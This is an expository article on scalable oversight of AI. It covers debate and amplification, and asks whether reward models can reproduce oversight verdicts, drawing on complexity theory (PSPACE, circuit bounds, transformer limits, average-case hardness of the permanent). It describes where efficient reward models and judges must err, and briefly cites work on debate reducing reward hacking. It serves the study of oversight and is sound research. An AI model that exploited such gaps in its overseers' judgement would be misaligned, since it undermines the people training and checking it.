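# Worst-case hardness and typical-case tractability of AI oversight verdicts

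## Debate, amplification, reward models and complexity classes

Debate and amplification are proposed methods for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides which one won. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to copies of an AI model and combining their answers. Both belong to scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to give AI systems reliable training feedback when their supervisors are less capable than the systems.

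Much of the theoretical interest in debate and amplification comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In an idealised debate, a judge with little computing power can reach correct verdicts on every problem in PSPACE, a very large class that almost certainly includes problems no practical computer can solve on every input. This is a difficulty for developers, who would usually want to train a model to reproduce the verdicts with little computation.

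### Why people cannot judge some outputs directly

Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, which helps only as far as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such a task or take in enough information to judge whether an AI system did it well. The results sometimes show whether it did, but waiting several years for growth figures to judge an economic policy is too slow for training.

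In other cases a person could check the work, but only with considerable effort. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a language model that drafts long legal contracts. Misplaced commas in them have cost companies and governments millions, so an expert would have to read the whole contract carefully to produce a single training label.

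People also miss errors they are able to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers short Python tasks and a coding agent that sometimes returned code with a defect the supplied tests did not catch. Programmers left the defect unresolved in 43 of 71 such cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The tasks were single functions, and the success rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second round, after participants had seen their earlier results, so inattention explains at least part of the failure. Harder tasks make the problem worse. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a person's approval does not indicate that work is correct when the task lacks clear criteria and human judgement on it is systematically flawed, as in weighing many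 pieces of overlapping evidence about whether an AI system is safe.

### How the two procedures reach a verdict

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two agents, Alice and Bob. Each agent answers a question, and they then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, Bob wins.

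A full justification of the choice would be a tree containing every consideration, the objections to each, the replies to those objections and so on, and it would be far too large to read. A debate follows only one branch. If both agents play well, they steer towards the point their disagreement depends on, and the judge needs to understand only that point. The method relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. They leave the question of where the claim holds to experiment.

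Amplification is based on the idea that a person who cannot answer a question may still be able to split it into subquestions. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The person asks one copy of the model to compare the costs, another to compare how useful the designs would be and another to look for risks, then weighs the replies. Each subquestion can be split again, so the one about usefulness might become questions about capacity, delays and the needs of particular groups of passengers. The model then trains on the combined answers until it can give them directly, without help from copies. The person repeats the process with the improved model, and each round lets the model answer a wider range of questions. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an exponentially large team of people. The paper's experiments used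 five algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program to split them, so they did not test whether people can split real questions this way.

Either procedure produces an oversight verdict, a judgement that an answer is correct or incorrect, or that one output is better than another.

### Copying the verdicts into a reward model

Training requires many verdicts. In reinforcement learning, the AI system being trained, called the policy, produces an output and receives a score. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and the cycle repeats. Producing a single score can take a lot of work. In the Google DeepMind experiments reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the policy wrote a solution to a mathematics problem and then, in another role, a critique of it. A weaker model read both and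 voted eight times on whether the solution was right. Six favourable votes gave a reward of 0.75.

That arrangement used no human judges. People are slower and cost more, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that developers typically collect human labels in advance, so the labels can end up describing outputs the policy no longer produces. Amplification also adds computation. Each training answer in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took between 3 and 10 calls to the model, and as many to a second model that imitated the person. This only about doubled the computation of ordinary training, because the researchers reused each answer some ten times and expanded only one level of the tree at a time. Expanding a whole tree would take far more. With three subquestions to every question and ten levels, the bottom level alone holds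 3¹⁰, or 59,049, questions.

A reward model avoids most of this work by scoring outputs in place of the full procedure. Developers run debate or amplification on a limited sample of questions and outputs, train a network to predict the recorded verdicts, and then train the policy on that network's scores. Any mistakes in the scores carry over into the policy. Elasky and colleagues note that a wrong approval reinforces flawed reasoning in the policy, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds reward from a good answer.

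Both 2018 papers anticipate a step of this kind, but the low-compute model has a different task in each. Irving and colleagues want a model that reads a finished debate and predicts the human judge's decision. This model computes the judge function, which maps a question and a finished debate transcript to a winner. The function is easy to compute by assumption, because debate is designed so that a weak judge can apply it. Using the model saves human time, though the agents must still hold a debate over every output. Christiano and colleagues suggest learning a reward function from the amplified overseer and training the model to maximise it. If the reward model sees only the question and a proposed answer, not the intermediate work, it must in effect compute the verdict function, which maps the question alone to the answer that debate or amplification would return. A weak judge does not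 guarantee that this function is easy to compute.

### From P to PSPACE

Complexity theorists measure how hard the verdict function can be to compute by how the resources required grow with *n*, the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough boundary of what is feasible. A running time like 2ⁿ, which doubles each time the input grows by one bit, is beyond that boundary.

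Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm *H*, give the agents unlimited computing power, and ask which questions *q* such a judge can settle. The answer depends on how much the agents are allowed to say. In the formulas below, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every".

| What happens | Formula | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| *H* answers the question itself | *H*(*q*) | P |
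| An agent supplies evidence *x* and *H* checks it | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| Alice claims *x*, Bob replies *y*, *H* decides | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| Claims and replies alternate for a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the question | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE |

P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find that evidence as quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, which *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) also uses. It is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with *n* variables can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. There are 2ⁿ settings to search, but anyone who has one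 that works can check it quickly by plugging it into the formula.

Letting Bob reply extends what the judge can decide. Alice wins only if she has a claim that survives every reply Bob could make, and the judge, who sees one claim and one reply, relies on Bob to have picked the most damaging one. Each extra round adds another alternation between Alice's choices and Bob's. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class of problems the judge can decide is PSPACE, which consists of all problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input length, however long the computation takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps if a description of its state stays small.

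Irving and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for any problem *L* in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps solves *L*. The proof is short because, by a textbook result, every PSPACE problem has a formula of the kind in the last row of the table. In the debate, Alice chooses a value at each ∃, Bob chooses one at each ∀, and *H* evaluates the result, so Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true. Amplification matches a different definition of PSPACE, as recursion to polynomial depth, so Irving and colleagues expect the two methods to have similar reach in theory.

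The judge's share of the work can be very small. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures it by the number of bits the judge has to read. Suppose a circuit of about a million logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob points to one gate where her value does not follow from its inputs. The judge can decide after reading 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate and three give its value and the values of its two inputs.

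All of this concerns perfect play. Theorem 1, which is offered as an analogy, assumes agents that can find the best move in an exponentially large tree of arguments. Lechner and colleagues point out that the existence of a winning strategy does not imply that a learning system can find it.

### A judge who cannot count the primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting the primes below 2ⁿ. A judge can test any single number for primality in polynomial time, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to test. The best algorithm the paper cites still takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, or about 10³⁰ for *n* = 200.

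With *n* = 4, the numbers run from 0 to 15, and six of them are prime: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to seven. The correct figures add up to six, so at least one of hers is false. Bob names a half with a false figure, Alice splits that half in turn, and they continue until a single number remains.

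| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and awards the debate to Bob. The judge did only four additions and one primality test, and never saw the column of true counts. If Alice had said six at the start, she could have given true counts at every step, and the judge's final test would have confirmed her answer whichever half Bob disputed, so her best opening move is to give the true count.

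Doubling the range adds one row to the table. For 200-bit numbers, the judge would do 200 additions and one primality test to settle a question that would otherwise take about 10³⁰ steps. A reward model given the transcript only has to imitate those additions and that test. Without the transcript, it has to determine whether a claim about the number of primes is true from the claim alone.

### Worst-case hardness

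A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm fails on some inputs. Those inputs may never arise in practice, and the problem counts as hard even if some efficient algorithm is right on all but a tiny fraction of inputs of every length. If P and PSPACE are different classes, the hardest problems in PSPACE are hard in this sense, and any polynomial-time reward model that predicts debate's verdicts on them from the question alone must sometimes be wrong.

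Computer scientists widely believe that P and PSPACE differ, though nobody has proved it. A proof would have to show that some problem solvable in memory proportional to the input size *n* cannot be solved in time *n*ᵏ for any fixed *k*. For decades the best lower bounds for general models of computation stood at about *n* log *n*. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) raised the figure to nearly *n*², which is still only a single fixed power. Based on the belief that the classes differ, Lechner and colleagues think it unlikely that any AI system, however capable, will solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE.

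A developer who wants to score a policy's outputs with little compute may thus expect a reward model to compute something that no efficient algorithm can compute on every input. Can an efficient model reproduce such hard verdicts, and does it matter if it fails on some?

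## What a worst-case bound says about a reward model

Whether an efficient reward model can reproduce debate's verdicts depends on which function it has to compute. This is the judge function if the model's input is the finished debate, and the verdict function if its input is only the question and a proposed answer.

### With the transcript and without it

Irving and colleagues expect a model that reads transcripts to be fairly easy to train. They assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the model could be less capable than the agents and learn from less data. Developers can also test it directly by showing the model and a person the same debate and comparing their decisions. To test a reward model that sees no transcript, they have to run a debate on every test question.

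In their 2026 work on how much a judge must read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write *V* for the judge function and *f* for the verdict function, which is the function the debate decides. If the two agents write 100 bits between them, anyone who can compute *V* can compute *f* by brute force, evaluating *V* on every possible transcript and working backwards from the last bit, keeping at each step the result that suits the agent who chose that bit. That takes 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations, or about 10³⁰. Many problems have a shortcut, since PSPACE includes everything in P, but the hardest ones presumably have none that works on every question.

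A reward model's task gets easier as it is given more of the transcript. In the debate about the number of primes below 2²⁰⁰, each exchange halves the range in dispute. Before the first exchange, the reward model would need about 10³⁰ steps to do the count. After 180 exchanges, the range holds 2²⁰ numbers, about a million, and an ordinary computer can count the primes among them almost instantly, so the reward model could finish the count by itself.

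The policy has the same problem as the reward model. Irving and colleagues run debates only during training. After training, an agent gives its opening answer and stops, although it could simulate a debate privately to improve that answer. To be right on every question, it would also have to compute the verdict function. Any limit on computing that function efficiently therefore applies to every system that answers without a debate, including the agent that debate was meant to train.

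### How few bits the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a function as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, across the question and the transcript, to decide correctly whenever the honest agent plays perfectly. In the 23-bit example, Alice wrote down the value at every gate of a circuit that computes the answer. She cannot do that for the hardest problems in PSPACE, because the circuit would presumably be far too large.

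The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues gets round this by having the agents argue about the judge's own computation:

1. Alice and Bob hold an ordinary debate, with a transcript of polynomial length.
2. A judge who read all of it would carry out a polynomial-time computation, which some circuit of *m* gates can perform. Alice writes down the value at every gate of that circuit.
3. Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, or points to the final output if it favours him.
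4. The judge reads the name of the gate, which takes log₂ *m* bits, and then three more bits to check it.

If the judge's circuit has *n*² gates for a question of *n* bits, the judge reads 2 log₂ *n* + 3 bits in total. For a million-bit question, this is 43 bits. The paper gives a figure of around 20 for a question of this length, which is close to the minimum, because a judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits to evaluate any function that depends on all *n*. A judge who chooses at random which bits to read, and may be wrong a third of the time, still needs to read at least log₂ *n* − 3.

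The converse also holds. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each position in the light of the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. When ℓ grows like log *n*, that number is polynomial, and a lookup table of polynomial size can describe the judge's whole procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore obtain an exact match:

PSPACE/poly = { *f* : the debate query complexity of *f* is at most O(log *n*) }

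The suffix "/poly" means the judge may use a polynomial amount of extra information that depends only on the length of the question.

A reward model that imitates this judge has very little to learn, because the agents do the hard computation. Geoffrey Irving describes the same division of labour in a comment on even more powerful protocols, where the agents do unbounded work in the background and the judge's work stays within a fixed polynomial. A reward model without a transcript has no agents to do that work. The theorem also assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power, and the paper lists the case of agents with limited computing power as an open problem.

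### Circuits and the exact bound

The assumption that P and PSPACE differ rules out a single efficient algorithm that is right on questions of every length. Developers could instead train a separate, larger network for each range of lengths, using any amount of computation for the training. Circuits cover this case because a trained network is a circuit for inputs of a given length. It performs a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, each of which breaks down into logic gates.

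A family of circuits contains one circuit for each input length *n*, and it has polynomial size if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. No common rule has to generate the circuits, and theorists call this freedom non-uniformity. It allows a circuit to contain answers that are hard to compute. For example, finding the exact number of primes below 2²⁰⁰ may take 10³⁰ steps, but the number fits in 200 bits, and a circuit with those bits built in could check any claim about the count with a few hundred gates. This method doesn't work for counting the primes below an arbitrary 200-bit number, because there are 2²⁰⁰ possible questions and no network could store all the answers.

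The bound concerns PSPACE-complete problems, the hardest problems in PSPACE. An efficient algorithm for any one of them would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in PSPACE.

**Assumption.** No family of polynomial-size circuits solves a PSPACE-complete problem.

Therefore, any family of polynomial-size reward models that predicts verdicts on such a problem from the question and answer alone will, at infinitely many input lengths, give the wrong verdict on at least one input.

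If a family made mistakes at only finitely many lengths, the models at those lengths could be replaced with complete tables of answers. The tables would be enormous but finite, so the result would be a polynomial-size family with no mistakes. This contradicts the assumption that no such family exists. The argument still applies when reward models produce scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, because comparing the scores for "yes" and "no" yields a verdict with twice the computation.

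A similar argument shows that the model must make more than *n*³ mistakes, not just one, at infinitely many lengths *n*. Otherwise, developers could store the mistaken inputs as exceptions and keep the model's size polynomial. The same holds for any other fixed power of *n*. The error rate can still be tiny. For *n* = 200, *n*³ is 8 million, out of about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible inputs.

### What would follow if the assumption were false

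The assumption that some PSPACE problems lack polynomial-size circuits is stronger than the assumption that P and PSPACE differ. Circuits can contain stored information that no efficient algorithm could find, so all PSPACE problems might have small circuits even if the two classes differ. Theorists doubt that they do, partly because Karp and Lipton's *Some connections between nonuniform and uniform complexity classes* (1980) shows that PSPACE would then equal Σ₂P, the class of problems that a judge can settle after one claim and one reply.

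A debate shows why. The standard PSPACE-complete problem is to decide whether a formula of the form ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … is true. Suppose a small circuit could decide all such formulas up to the required length. Alice's only move would be to write down the circuit, and Bob's only move would be to name a formula that exposes an error. He could name one on which the circuit's answers are inconsistent. For example, the circuit might output "true" for a formula beginning "there exists an *x*" but "false" both when *x* is 0 and when *x* is 1, which the judge could check by running the circuit three times. Bob could instead name a formula with no variables left to choose, which the judge can evaluate directly. If Bob cannot find an error of either kind, the circuit is right on formulas with no choices left, hence on those with one, hence on those with two, and so on up to the original question.

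A small reward model with no errors on PSPACE would thus make long debates unnecessary, since Alice could present the model itself as her whole argument. Bob would also be unnecessary. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a judge can verify any PSPACE claim by asking a single untrusted agent random questions, and Alice's circuit could answer them.

### What a transformer can compute

Most language models, and reward models built from them, are transformers. These networks process all the words of an input in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so a longer input adds computation to each layer but does not add layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that one pass through such a network can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, if the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved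 by circuits of polynomial size and constant depth whose gates can count their inputs.

The bound is unconditional for a single transformer applied to questions of every length. The version of TC⁰ that describes such a transformer contains only problems solvable with logarithmic memory, and theorists proved in the 1960s that polynomial memory solves strictly more. Any such model that scores an answer in one pass must therefore get some PSPACE verdicts wrong, whether or not P equals PSPACE. The proof does not extend to using a different network for each length, so that case still requires the assumption about circuits.

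A model that writes out its reasoning can compute more, because it reads each word it writes before producing the next. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, related what a transformer can compute to the number of steps it writes. A logarithmic number of steps adds little. With a linear number and a small change to the architecture, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed, finite memory reading the input. With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P. Polynomial-length reasoning therefore removes the weakness of the single pass, but it cannot solve the hardest problems in PSPACE unless P equals PSPACE. It also uses some of the computation that a reward model was supposed to save.

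### What the bound leaves open

The bound gives very little information about how often a reward model fails. The number of mistakes must outgrow every polynomial in the input length, but it could be as high as half of all inputs, the error rate of a coin toss. A claim about the proportion of mistakes requires average-case hardness, a stronger property defined for a particular distribution of questions. The input lengths at which the model fails might also be far apart.

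The bound also does not identify which questions are difficult. These can differ between reward models, and a developer could always make a model answer any single question correctly by storing the answer. The proof shows only that the model would run out of storage before all its mistakes could be corrected this way.

The bound also doesn't specify the question length at which failures must begin. It would hold even if a family of reward models made no mistakes on questions shorter than a billion bits. Concrete lower bounds are very weak. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best one known for an explicit problem in NP is about 5*n* gates, or 5,000 gates for a 1,000-bit question. A network with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or word fragment, and each operation takes many gates. Even a slightly better lower bound would be a breakthrough.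 Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if the judge needed log₂ *n* + 6 bits for some problem in NP, instead of the known minimum of log₂ *n*, that problem would require circuits of at least 8*n* gates, which is more than anyone has proved.

Finally, the hard questions may never come up. The bound covers every string of *n* bits, including strings that no user would type and no policy would produce. It also applies to the verdicts of perfect debaters, while the verdicts in any real training set come from agents with limited computing power.

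### Literal and analogical readings

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. The analogies are meant to show that the feedback need not be the limiting factor, and that the limit may instead be the models' capacity or the developers' ability to train them. The researchers also match each length of debate to a type of training. Supervised learning, in which a model imitates labelled examples, corresponds to P, single-agent reinforcement learning to NP, and games between agents to the larger classes. A reward model trained on pairs of questions and verdicts uses supervised learning on labels that a game produced.

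In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger (2020) extended the approach to other proposals for supervising AI. He assumed that the person can solve exactly the problems in P, that the models can be arbitrarily powerful, and that the person can consult them during training. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a strategy under which any optimally trained model answers correctly. The person must know that training has reached the optimum but need not be able to verify the answers. The results below include a correction that Hubinger published in July 2020.

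| Class | Problems it contains | Proposals shown to access it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Amplification; recursive reward modelling, in which trained models help people evaluate the next model; market making, in which one model predicts a person's view and another offers arguments to change the prediction |
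| NEXP | "Yes" answers checkable in exponential time | Debate in which agents can cross-examine each other |
| R | Solvable by any algorithm that always finishes | Amplification and market making, if people can refer to texts too long to read |

Amplification appears above PSPACE because Hubinger's version has no limit on the depth of recursion. A question such as "which symbol is in cell *x* of the computer's memory at time *t*?" is short even when *t* is exponentially large, and its answer depends on a few similar questions about time *t* − 1. Following these questions back to the start reproduces an exponentially long computation. Irving and colleagues had in mind recursion of polynomial depth, which gives PSPACE. Theorists have proved that EXP is larger than P, but they have not proved this for PSPACE. No single polynomial-time reward model can therefore reproduce all the verdicts of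 Hubinger's idealised amplification.

Hubinger's proof for recursive reward modelling assumes that the reward model is also optimal, so that it matches the person's evaluation on every input. That evaluation measures how far the agent's answer is from the one the person would give with the model's help. Under these assumptions, a reward model can reproduce any verdict, however much computation it takes. The catalogue therefore compares the feedback that different proposals could provide in principle. It does not show whether a small model could learn to provide that feedback.

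A commenter on Hubinger's post drew a pessimistic conclusion from the theorems. The commenter argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, but these proposals would solve such problems if training reached its optimum, so real training cannot reach it. Since the existing safety arguments describe optimal models, they would not show that real ones are safe.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, replied that the argument takes literally an analogy in which P represents what a person can do unaided. Without the analogy, the first premise is that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people cannot solve, which is much less plausible. Shah also pointed out that P fits human ability badly. A person can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP, but cannot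 multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a problem in P. In his view, the proofs illustrate how a proposal is supposed to outperform a person. He found the original debate proof the most convincing, because narrowing down a disagreement is also the reason to expect debate to reward honesty in practice. Hubinger's proofs have people simulate a computer step by step, which Shah did not expect anyone to do.

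Hubinger accepted part of the reader's argument, agreeing that conclusions about optimal models do not automatically carry over to real ones. He said researchers would need guarantees that hold away from the optimum. Shah still thought the proofs were worth having, and compared them to convergence proofs for reinforcement learning algorithms, which make an algorithm more trustworthy even though real training violates their assumptions.

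In a later forum answer, Irving argued that a proof about interactive protocols is informative about practice only if it relativises, meaning that it still works when everyone involved can consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Human judgement resembles an oracle because nobody can write it out as a circuit. Taken literally, the theorem IP = PSPACE implies that interrogating one agent is as good as a debate between two. But the theorem does not relativise, because its proof rewrites the computation being checked as algebra, which is impossible for a black box. With a typical oracle, a single agent can no longer reach everything in PSPACE. The debate theorem does relativise, because the judge only has to be run on the finished transcript. Irving suspected that further obstacles would rule out the result placing market making in R, though he had not formalised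 them.

The logarithmic reading time depends on the same issue. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, Alice writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, so both agents must know the judge's circuit, and the paper lists opaque judges and human value judgements as open problems. If one step of the computation is a person's opinion of a page of text, the judge can check that step only by having the person read the page. The judge function may still be easy to compute, but reading a few dozen bits would no longer be enough.

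## When worst-case hardness implies hardness on average

Worst-case hardness barely constrains the error rate, so complexity theorists also study distributional problems. A distributional problem is a pair (*L*, *D*), where *L* is a yes-or-no problem and *D* gives, for each size *n*, the probability of each input of that size. For a reward model given no transcript, *L* is the verdict function and *D* is the distribution of questions and answers the model has to score.

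### Wrong answers and "don't know"

*Average-Case Complexity*, a survey by Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), shows why polynomial expected running time fails as a definition of efficiency on average. Suppose an algorithm takes *n*² steps on all *n*-bit inputs except 2ⁿᐟ² of them, where it takes 2ⁿᐟ² steps. The exceptions are so rare that they add only one step to the average. If a different type of machine squares every running time, each exception takes 2ⁿ steps and the average becomes exponential, although the slow inputs are the same. Median running time is no better, since it can be polynomial for an algorithm that takes exponential time on 30% of inputs.

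In 1986 Leonid Levin proposed a definition that allows long running times if they are rare enough. For some polynomial *p* and some ε > 0, the running time *t* must satisfy

Pr[*t* ≥ *T*] ≤ *p*(*n*) / *T*^ε for every *T*.

With *p*(*n*) = *n*, ε = ½ and *n* = 100, the algorithm may run for 10⁸ steps or more on at most 1% of inputs, and for 10¹² steps or more on at most 0.01%.

In practice, someone would stop the algorithm before it finished the slowest inputs, and Levin's definition has an equivalent form based on this. An errorless heuristic scheme takes an input and a tolerance δ, runs in time polynomial in *n*/δ, and returns either the correct answer or, on at most a share δ of inputs, "don't know". A heuristic scheme has the same time limit but may return wrong answers on up to a share δ of inputs, without indicating which ones.

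An errorless algorithm becomes a heuristic one if it replaces each "don't know" with a coin toss, which is wrong about half the time. Turning a heuristic algorithm into an errorless one would require a way to tell which answers are wrong. Reward models normally score every output, so they are heuristic algorithms. An errorless reward model would be much more useful because, with δ = 1%, developers could hold debates on the 1% of outputs it declined to score, and every verdict would be right.

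A distributional problem is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on at least a 1/*n*ᶜ share of inputs, for some fixed *c*. Bogdanov and Trevisan report a result by Ryan O'Donnell that, for NP as a whole, assuming that some problem is hard on a 1/*n*ᶜ share of inputs is essentially equivalent to assuming that some problem is hard on nearly half of them.

### Why an efficient process must produce the inputs

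Most of the theory considers only samplable distributions, which are those that some polynomial-time randomised algorithm can generate. Bogdanov and Trevisan say one can argue that any distribution found in nature should be samplable. A language model's output distribution is samplable because the model generates text one word at a time with limited computation.

A sampler can have information about an input that the solving algorithm lacks. For example, it can multiply two large random primes and output only the product, which no known efficient algorithm can factor. Samplable distributions can therefore contain problems that are easy to generate but hard to solve.

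Without this restriction, average-case complexity would be equivalent to worst-case complexity. Levin found a distribution on which any efficient algorithm that does well enough on average can be turned into one that is right on every input, but no efficient process is known to generate that distribution. With the restriction, the theory has its own version of the hardest problem in NP. The input consists of a string, a time limit and a description of a machine that can make guesses, and the problem is whether some sequence of guesses makes the machine accept the string in time. Few people would ever ask a question of this form, but Russell Impagliazzo and Levin proved that if the problem is easy on average for random inputs, then every problem in NP is easy on average for every samplable distribution.

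### The permanent of a random matrix

For some problems, worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness. The standard example is computing the permanent of a square matrix, which is a sum of products. Each product multiplies one entry from each row, with no two entries in the same column, and the sum includes every such product. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20 × 20 matrix, the sum has 20! products, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

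Computing permanents is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and theorists believe no efficient algorithm can compute the permanent of every matrix. Debate can settle any claim about a permanent because adding the products one at a time takes little memory.

The calculation here uses arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, which keeps only the remainder after division by *p*. Rao (2020), in *Lecture 14*, gives the following way to turn an evaluator that is right on most matrices into one that is very likely right on any particular matrix. Let *p* be larger than 3(*n* + 1), and suppose the evaluator is wrong on at most 1/(3(*n* + 1)) of all *n* × *n* matrices. To find the permanent of a matrix *M*:

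1. Choose a matrix *X* uniformly at random.
2. Ask the evaluator for the permanents of *M* + *X*, *M* + 2*X*, and so on up to *M* + (*n* + 1)*X*.
3. Find the polynomial of degree at most *n* that passes through these *n* + 1 values, and compute its value at 0.

The permanent of *M* + *tX* is a sum of products of *n* entries, and each entry contains *t* at most once, so it is a polynomial *f*(*t*) of degree at most *n*. The values of *f* at any *n* + 1 distinct points determine the polynomial, and therefore also *f*(0), which is the permanent of *M*.

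For example, let *p* = 11, let *M* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *X* have rows (5, 1) and (2, 7).

| *t* | Rows of *M* + *tX* modulo 11 | Permanent modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 3), (5, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 4), (7, 7) | 6 |
| 3 | (5, 5), (9, 3) | 5 |

For a polynomial of degree at most 2, *f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3). This gives 12 − 18 + 5 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. The direct calculation, 1 × 4 + 2 × 3, also gives 10.

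The method never queries the evaluator on *M* itself, where the evaluator may be wrong. For any nonzero *t*, every entry of *tX* is uniformly random, and adding *M* only shifts the values, so each query taken separately is a uniformly random matrix, whatever *M* is. The queries are related, since they all lie on one line, but this does not affect the bound on the total error.

For *n* = 20, the method makes 21 queries, and the smallest suitable prime is 67. If the evaluator is wrong on at most 1 in 63 matrices, the chance that any of the 21 answers is wrong is at most 21/63, or one third. The formula for the last step is

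*f*(0) = 21*f*(1) − 210*f*(2) + 1330*f*(3) − … + *f*(21),

with coefficients from the 21st row of Pascal's triangle. The result is right with probability at least 2/3 for every matrix *M*. Running the method 101 times with fresh random matrices and taking the most common result raises this above 99.5%, at a cost of 2,121 queries.

If no efficient randomised algorithm can compute the permanent of every matrix, then no efficient evaluator can keep its error rate below 1/(3(*n* + 1)) at every size, because this method would turn that evaluator into such an algorithm. Working modulo a small prime does not make the problem easier in general, because the remainders for several small primes together determine the exact permanent. For a 20 × 20 matrix of 0s and 1s, the ten primes from 67 to 107 are enough. Like the worst-case bound, this result applies as *n* grows. An ordinary computer can still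 find a 20 × 20 permanent in a few million steps.

### How much error the method can tolerate

An error rate of 1 in 63 is a strict requirement, but more queries allow a higher one. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) explains how to do this with an algorithm by Welch and Berlekamp, which recovers polynomials from values that contain errors. With 63 queries for *n* = 20, the algorithm finds the right polynomial even if 21 answers are wrong. An evaluator that is wrong on one matrix in nine gives seven wrong answers on average, and the chance of 22 or more is less than a third. For large primes, other methods tolerate many more errors. According to *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdos-Renyi Hypergraphs* (2019), computing permanents is hard even for an evaluator that only has to be right on a 1/*n*ᶜ share of random matrices, under a standard worst-case assumption.

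These methods need at least *n* + 1 different values of *t*, so they do not work if the prime stays small while the matrix grows. *Permanental rank versus determinantal rank of random matrices over finite fields* (2025) notes that for a fixed prime, nobody knows whether computing the permanent for 99% of matrices is as hard as computing it for all of them.

The results also concern an evaluator that returns the permanent, whereas a reward model judges a claimed value. One could recover the permanent modulo 67 by having the reward model judge all 67 possible values. If the model is wrong on a share ε of random claims, it misjudges at least one value for at most 67ε of the matrices. The original method therefore works if ε is at most 1/(67 × 63), or 1 in 4,221. Worst-case hardness rules out only error rates this low, and even a model that always answers "incorrect" is wrong on just 1 random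 claim in 67.

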